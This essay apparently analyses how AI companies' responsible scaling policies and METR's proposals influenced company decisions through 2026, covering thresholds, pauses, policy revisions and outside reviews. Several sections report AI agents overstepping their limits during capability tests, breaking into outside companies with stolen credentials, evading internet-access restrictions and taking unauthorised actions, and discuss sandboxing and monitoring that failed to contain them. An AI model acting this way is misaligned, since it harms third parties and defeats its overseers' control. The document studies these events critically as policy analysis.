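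The formal responses in METR's list of 2024 posts all went to American federal bodies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security. They concerned draft guidance and reporting requirements, not the three laws discussed here.

In one case the influence clearly went the other way, from government rules to METR. In August 2025 METR (2025) published an example of a safety and security framework, with sections on serious incidents, independent assessors and monitoring after release. The framework drew mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on "Common Elements". By then METR was helping companies follow rules that governments had set.

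Anthropic's position is better documented. After the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed the companies' safety plans and argued that governments needed to "enforce the transparency of these plans". Seven months later, California passed SB 53, which does roughly that. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had long advocated risk assessment requirements, citing SB 53. These statements show that Anthropic wanted such a law before it passed, though many others did too.

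METR's best claim to have influenced SB 53 may date from September 2023, when ARC Evals cited a California state senator's press release. The senator was almost certainly Scott Wiener, who was then proposing AI safety legislation and later wrote SB 53. If so, the idea had reached him two years before the law passed, possibly through ARC Evals. But by 2025 Wiener could also draw on the Seoul commitments and the published policies of twelve companies, and the duties in SB 53 are closer to what those companies were already doing than to the pause that ARC Evals had proposed.

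## What companies did under their policies

The new laws mostly hold companies to frameworks that the companies write themselves, so the laws' effect depends largely on whether those frameworks change what companies do. A promise about dangerous models requires little of a company until it has such a model. Since 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as having reached a threshold in their frameworks, and in 2026 both paused some of their training. Anthropic's policy probably changed its decisions about the risk of biological weapons. The pauses are weaker evidence that the policies changed what companies did, because the companies were mostly reacting to accidents.

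A company may do what its policy requires for reasons unrelated to the policy. For example, it would protect its model weights from thieves who could sell them to a competitor, even if it weren't worried about terrorists using them. If the company would have paid for the same protection anyway, the policy had no effect on its security. A decision is better evidence of a policy's influence when it was expensive and the company had little other reason to make it. Outsiders can usually see the decision, but they often have to rely on the company to explain the reason.

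| Decision | Trigger | Known cost | Did the policy call for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025: Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Staff warning about biological weapons | A short delay | Yes, if tests confirmed the danger |
| May 2025: Anthropic applies ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Possible help to novices with biological weapons | Strict filtering of biology questions | Yes |
| From July 2025: OpenAI treats some models as "High" | Dangerous ability that it could not rule out | Extra safeguards | Yes |
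| August and September 2026: OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" hacking ability, at first only suspected | Some internal work paused, limited access | Yes |
| Summer 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Models had attacked outside organisations | Two weeks at OpenAI, several at Anthropic | No threshold triggered it |
| September 2026: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | A planned release | Unclear |
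| 10 November 2026: Anthropic declares its AI research threshold met | Expected progress of future models | None announced | Yes, but it required no pause |
| 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces a training delay | "A higher standard of safety" | At least six weeks | Apparently not |

### Anthropic and biological weapons

In February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to present their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, he told the team to take the time it needed for rigorous tests, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had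 feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

The delay was short, but it is good evidence that the policy mattered, because Anthropic had financial and competitive reasons to launch sooner. If the tests had shown that the model reached the threshold, Anthropic would have needed its ASL-3 safeguards, which it was still preparing. Without them, it would have had to weaken the model or postpone the launch. The policy gave the safety team a specific question to answer and Amodei a reason to wait for the answer, although a careful company might have investigated such a warning without a policy. However, the account comes from Anthropic, and the test results allowed the launch to go ahead.

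Three months later, however, evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and Anthropic released it on the assumption that it needed ASL-3 safeguards. These included measures to block dangerous answers and stronger protection for the model's weights. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise "something like COVID".

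The filtering annoyed some legitimate users, since a question about a dangerous germ may come from a student or a vaccine researcher. In October 2026 Amodei included the filtering in a list of safety decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi calls it "crazy aggressive" and accepts that the listed decisions had substantial costs, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Without a policy, fear of a disaster and the resulting lawsuits might still have led Anthropic to do some filtering. That fear is less likely to have led to such strict filtering on launch day, when Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous.

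Anthropic followed the rule then in force but had dropped an earlier one. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn that a model was approaching it, before training an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy now had thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed the system in October 2024. Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether it could release itself from that commitment by revising the policy.

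In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of these safeguards, the classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and said it had not noticed the gap earlier. As a result it raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is. Outsiders could not have learned from the May 2025 announcement whether the safeguards worked. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a risk report that its policy requires, so the policy probably helped make the failure public.

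### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for biological and chemical risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer for its user. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In both cases it acted as a precaution, without proof that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. Both companies added safeguards when their tests were uncertain, whereas Barnes had worried that companies would treat weak tests as proof of safety.

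The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a "High" model before release and for a "Critical" model during development. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

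This is the clearest case of OpenAI's framework affecting how its own staff could use an unreleased model. But OpenAI had another reason to be careful, because it had discovered in July that its models had broken into another company. After that, letting staff run a model that was better at hacking without new controls would have been reckless, whatever its rating. The framework may have determined which controls OpenAI chose, and it gave the company a reason to tell the public about the danger before the release.

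### Accidents during the tests

During a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its AI had been responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

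Other companies then found or disclosed similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. A few days later, Meta reported that its Muse model had reached the internet through a configuration error during a cybersecurity test and hacked a company. Google said in September that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

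In these cases, the dangerous-capability evaluations themselves caused the harm. To find out how well a model can hack, testers may remove the safeguards that normally make it refuse, so a fault in the test environment can let the model out without them. Anthropic's models were running without their normal cyber safeguards for this reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

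OpenAI announced in August that it had, for two weeks, paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its actions. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their previous jobs.

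These decisions were expensive, and they resemble a pause commitment in that the companies stopped until their safeguards improved. But an accident triggered them, not a test result that crossed a threshold. Both companies also had strong legal and commercial reasons to stop, since their products had just broken into other people's computers. A company with no safety policy would probably have paused too. Perhaps the policies made a pause easier to arrange, because staff had already thought about when they might need one, but neither company has given evidence of this.

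In September OpenAI paused training again after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Capability thresholds handle this kind of problem badly because they measure what a model can do, while the researchers were worried about what it did without permission. An extremely capable model could be free of this fault even if a model of ordinary ability had it.

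Anthropic's framework covered this kind of danger by then. The first threat in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is misalignment in high-stakes settings, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". It also counted sandboxing, which confines a model to a closed environment during training and tests, among its safeguards, but these had failed to prevent the accidents.

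OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version, according to a news item linked beside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The cancellation therefore delayed OpenAI but did not take it out of the market.

### The threshold for automated AI research

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up the development of AI. Faster development could outpace safeguards. If progress doubles in speed, a company has half as long to prepare for the next harmful ability.

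*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet this threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold in the second way by expecting such a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. This makes sense for a warning, since benchmark results show only how fast research was going some months earlier.

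In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had determined that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". Eight days earlier, it had told investors only that it might "imminently" make that determination. On 9 November, it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not appear to have met the threshold. This is compatible with the declaration the next day, which was based on expectations about future models.

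METR had been studying the same question inside Anthropic, where it spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Because the interval includes 2, these scores alone were not enough to show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling.

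In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated that figures in the unpublished version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on later evidence, that the threshold looked "already" crossed.

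This threshold included a number but was less precise than the British government had asked for in 2023, since people with unusually good information still disagreed about it. They had to estimate what progress would have been without AI, which nobody could observe.

METR published its findings on 5 November, and Anthropic made its declaration five days later. METR's review may have hastened the declaration, but the dates are also consistent with Anthropic reaching the same view by itself. Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November that it was close. It may have known METR's conclusions by then, because it had the right to remove confidential information before publication. It also had a legal reason to be frank with investors, since a false or misleading prospectus can lead to lawsuits.

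The policy did not require Anthropic to stop. At this threshold the company plans to record its critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by its models and staff. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi had called the current edition "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", which fits this case.

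Anthropic had already completed one item in the plan. In February 2026, it set a goal of becoming better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bug bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but publishing a deadline probably made the work harder to postpone.

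A pause at this threshold would have undermined Anthropic's plans. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the October prospectus that the company's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. Anthropic declared the threshold met despite a commercial reason to keep quiet, but its policy did not require a pause, which would have been the most expensive response.

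### A six-week delay

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first stage of training, of its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

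Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* noted that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its original prospectus on 26 October. The company's declaration on 10 November that the threshold had been met therefore did not cause the delay, though Anthropic may have seen the threshold coming when it decided to wait.

Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, but this is a poor guide to how costly investors thought the delay would be, because funds that track a stock index had to buy the shares at the close. Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date and that the company alone would decide when it was ready. These are fair objections to a voluntary delay, though the outside evaluators who have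 begun working inside Anthropic could in principle check both the date and the decision.

Anthropic was also holding back some finished models. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*, Amodei said the company had postponed launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. These delays are closer to what ARC Evals proposed in 2023. Anthropic had earlier held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei estimated that this gave up much of a several-month lead. The company kept selling other new models in the meantime, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its listing.

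Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, but much work could count as either, and the company decides how to classify it. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

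### Hiring and security spending

The policies may have had their largest effect long before companies reached any threshold. Amodei told the 2023 summit in Britain that Anthropic's security, red-teaming and other safety teams had needed to hire many more people to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 requirements in time. This fits Painter's observation that written policies make companies more willing to hire for such work.

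Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready when it released Claude Opus 4, which gives Amodei's account some support. But Anthropic was growing quickly and would have hired security staff anyway. Isolating the policy's effect would require knowing how many people the company was already planning to hire when it adopted the policy, and what managers said when they asked for more. The board or an auditor with access to old budgets could find this out. METR's long study in 2026 was about the speed of research, so it did not test Amodei's claim.

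Anthropic's published numbers are about its response to more recent dangers. By late 2026 it had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic hopes that such clusters will protect its algorithmic secrets as well as its weights. A company with valuable secrets would want that protection even if it thought its models were harmless.

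### Independent assessments

Outside assessors have been fairly critical, though most have graded documents and general practices. In December 2025 SaferAI, the nonprofit that had helped G42 with its framework, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their policies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C.

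Neither exercise can show what a policy caused, because a company's existing caution might explain both its good policy and its high score. Still, the scores make it harder to believe that the policies had turned even the leading companies into models of careful management.

METR's reviews go deeper than those of other assessors because Anthropic shows it material that they never see. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The outside review had apparently led Anthropic to change its argument, a modest but direct effect on the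 company's conduct.

Other people can check only part of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also depends on the companies for access, and would lose much of its value as a reviewer without it. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some reassurance that this dependence has not silenced it.

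## How the companies revised their policies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise to pause that it had made in 2023 and kept only narrower promises that depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reserved a similar freedom for themselves a year earlier. Anthropic's general promise was therefore no longer in force when the company announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next model. These revisions bear on the question of influence because a company shows how much it values an idea only when keeping it becomes difficult.

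| Version of Anthropic's policy | Main changes | Promise to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Triggers for misuse and autonomous replication | General |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replication no longer triggers safeguards, new threshold for AI research, fewer fixed rules for tests | General |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes, no promise to define the next safety level in advance | General |
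| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | General |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Only in two situations involving competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research | As in 3.0, with a note that Anthropic may pause in other cases |
| 3.2, April 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unchanged |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New threshold for novel weapons | Unchanged |
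| 3.4, July 2026 | Threshold for AI research revised again, changes to risk reports | Unchanged |

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reaching the old threshold would from then on prompt only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out which threats mattered, and that it no longer thought the ability to replicate autonomously, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3 safeguards.

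The clearest sign of ARC Evals' influence on the policy was therefore a binding rule for about 13 months. But Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research in the same edition, and a few months later Painter described a similar shift in his own worries. Anthropic's views may have been changing along with the nonprofit's.

Anthropic also gave up many of its fixed rules for testing. In 2023 it had specified its tests in advance, but now it had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best tests available at the time. This is stricter in principle, since a weak test that finds nothing is no longer enough. But Anthropic judges its own argument, and outsiders can check a score more easily than an argument. The company also extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It dropped the sixfold safety buffer because it did not think the science was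 good enough to say how large a buffer should be.

Anthropic made some of these changes after reviewing its own compliance and finding four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder replication tasks without updating the policy. It had run some tests without standard techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

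The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. But it responded to the late tests and the missing buffer by relaxing the rules it had broken. A three-day delay was a poor reason to double the interval between tests. Anthropic's better reason was that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of quality.

In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so numbered levels made the policy needlessly complicated. A spokesperson later dated the change to October 2024, but the changelog lists it under 31 March 2025. Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards less than two months after that date.

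In mid-May 2025, the month of that release, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's refusals than from theft by an employee. This is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the standard shortly before it had to meet it. ARC Evals had wanted developers to be confident that no malicious actor could steal the weights.

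None of these editions removed the central promise. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Version 3.0: plans and recommendations

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of what it called a collective action problem. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

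The company therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its policy covers four dangers: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets, and automated research in fields such as AI.

On novel weapons, Anthropic's own plan differs greatly from what it recommends. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make even well-resourced groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share its findings with policymakers.

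Anthropic presents its recommendations as what it would take to keep catastrophic risks low. As thezvi pointed out, anything less is therefore insufficient by Anthropic's own account. Anthropic argues that one company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone, and cites as an example RAND's judgement that its fifth level of security is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. That is a good reason not to promise the fifth level, but for novel weapons Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth.

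Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals for its security, safeguards, alignment work and policy proposals. It grades its own progress and can change the goals, although it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals. One required it only to launch ambitious research projects on security, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

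Anthropic's Risk Reports are more demanding. Every three to six months, the company has to describe its models' dangerous abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

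Anthropic must get outside review only when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and can publish their criticisms, including those of Anthropic's conduct. They must have no financial interest in the company and no close relationships with anyone who works there.

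These are serious conditions, but the reviewers receive the report only after the executives have approved it, and within a week of when the board and the trust receive it. They then have 30 days to comment, so they may be judging a decision that Anthropic has already made. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

### The remaining promises to pause

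Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own measures are at least as good.

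Anthropic's rewritten policy does not require it to wait if its competitors are within a few months of it and at least one of them is careless. This is close to the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, and it may well be the usual one, since Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

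Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If a competitor catches up, Anthropic may proceed with its model even if the model is no less dangerous than before.

The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that Anthropic had said it would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This overstates the change, because Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop but did not promise to continue. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. This corrects the misunderstanding but does not restore the commitment, since a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it.

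### Moving thresholds

Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. It had the most trouble with the threshold for automated AI research. In version 3.0, a model would reach this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace of progress. This is harder to double, because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

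Its example shows how much a doubling involves. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

In July Anthropic ruled out another interpretation of the threshold. Without help from AI, AI progress might slow to half its former speed. If that help only kept progress at its former speed, AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants the threshold to mark the point where AI progress becomes self-reinforcing.

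The July change made the threshold harder to reach, and a company invites suspicion when it keeps redefining a threshold as its models get closer to it. But four months later Anthropic still declared that it had met the threshold.

The threshold for novel weapons became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model met it by giving significant help to a team trying to make such a weapon. Since May 2026, the model has had to substitute for one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise need to recruit. However, the weapon now only has to threaten a disaster comparable to COVID-19, rather than one that is far worse.

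Some other changes strengthened outside control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must disclose each redaction in a public report. Anthropic also weakened one internal check. It had promised to show complete reports to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest.

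### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, replacing the four grades of risk with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". The company stopped tracking persuasion as a source of catastrophic risk. It continued to track cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and gave AI self-improvement its own category.

OpenAI also added a clause under which it may adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. ARC Evals had wanted a company in this position to admit that continuing was unsafe, whereas OpenAI would have to conclude that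 its adjustment was safe enough.

Google DeepMind published a second edition of its framework in February 2025. The new edition matched recommended security levels to its capability thresholds, which the 2024 edition had not done, and addressed the danger of a model deliberately deceiving its developers. But the company described some of the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that it might not adopt them unless other developers adopted similar ones. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments.

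Google DeepMind had therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry before Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both cited the ARC Evals post in the first editions of their policies, so they could have taken the idea of a competitor clause from it. But companies under commercial pressure have reason enough to add such a clause without a nonprofit's suggestion.

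### Two answers to a dangerous race

In 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) and Anthropic took different positions on what a careful company should do if its rivals are reckless. Anthropic said in version 1.0 of its policy that other companies' dangerous models did not make its own acceptable, except in an extreme emergency. ARC Evals worried in a post that responsible scaling policies could even increase risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved at full speed. It therefore suggested that a company might continue development in some scenarios.

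| | Anthropic, version 1.0 | ARC Evals, 2023 | Anthropic, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can rivals' conduct justify continuing? | Only in an extreme emergency | Yes, as a last resort | Yes |
| What must the company do first? | Consult governments | Exhaust other options, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Compare its risks and safeguards with its competitors' |
| What must it admit? | Its case for loosening restrictions, as far as possible | That its scaling is no longer safe | That its models pose significant risks, if it thinks they do |
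| Who has to know? | Governments, and the public as far as possible | Employees, the board and state authorities | The board and the trust, which must approve, plus staff and the public |
| What happens otherwise? | It pauses | It pauses | No general duty to pause |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy resembles the ARC Evals provision more than the company's original rule, which required its models to be safe enough whatever anyone else did. Anthropic now allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its models add relatively little to a danger that other developers' systems already pose. Other developers could make the same argument about their own models.

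Anthropic has also adopted much of the openness that ARC Evals asked for. It says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

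ARC Evals made advocacy a condition of continuing development, while Anthropic only required itself to cover advocacy in a report. As worded, that requirement would let Anthropic comply by reporting that it had done very little. ARC Evals also wanted any company that continued development to keep working with governments on immediate, binding limits for every developer, including itself.

The greatest difference is in what happens by default. Suppose a model could help a well-funded group design a new biological weapon, and the company's security could not keep out a state's hackers. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have had to stop until its security was good enough. Under the ARC Evals proposal, a company would also have had to stop, unless its rivals had made the risk unacceptable and it had tried everything else. Version 3.0 makes continuing the ordinary case rather than a last resort.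 Anthropic can continue if it judges that the benefits justify the risks, unless it is well ahead or all its competitors are careful.

The extra requirements for marginal risk analysis also apply only if Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high. Its 2026 reports rated the main risks as "low" or "very low", so it does not appear to have had to meet them. ARC Evals' clause would similarly have relied on a company's own judgement of the risk.

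Anthropic had started to move in this direction before 2026. It said in a footnote to version 2.0 that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and press the American government to regulate. This footnote is closer to the ARC Evals provision than anything in version 1.0, and it matters to the dispute over whether Anthropic later broke its word.

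### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic published an assessment of its original strategy alongside the new policy. It thought the original policy had made it develop stronger safeguards and had encouraged competitors to adopt similar frameworks. It had also hoped that thresholds would create agreement about the risks, and that governments would be ready to act by the time the necessary safeguards were beyond any one company, but neither hope had been fully met.

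Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company could add safeguards as a precaution, but it had only a weak case for asking others to do the same.

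This uncertainty is a good reason not to rely on thresholds to persuade governments. It is a weaker reason to drop the promise to pause, because it had not prevented Anthropic from applying ASL-3 safeguards, at what the company called reasonable cost. Anthropic's more important reason was that later safeguards might be impossible without help from others. It could have defined them loosely enough to meet easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. It could also have kept the promise and accepted that it might have to stop for a long time, as ARC Evals had suggested for the most extreme dangers. Anthropic rejected this because its rivals would have continued.

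Karnofsky, who had helped with the wording of the ARC Evals post, supported the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his personal defence of it, he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself so that it could not give in to temptation later.

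He is right about the exception, as the footnote in version 2.0 shows. But Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the previous policy had committed the company to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to" whether other developers did the same. So people who read the earlier policy as a promise to pause understood its main commitment correctly, even if they overlooked the exception.

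According to thezvi, Karnofsky also thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals are better. Thezvi adds that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Karnofsky did work there when it revised them in 2025. His view deserves attention because he helped develop the original idea and had reason to want it to succeed, but his wife's stake in Anthropic also gives him a financial reason to prefer a policy that does not stop the company.

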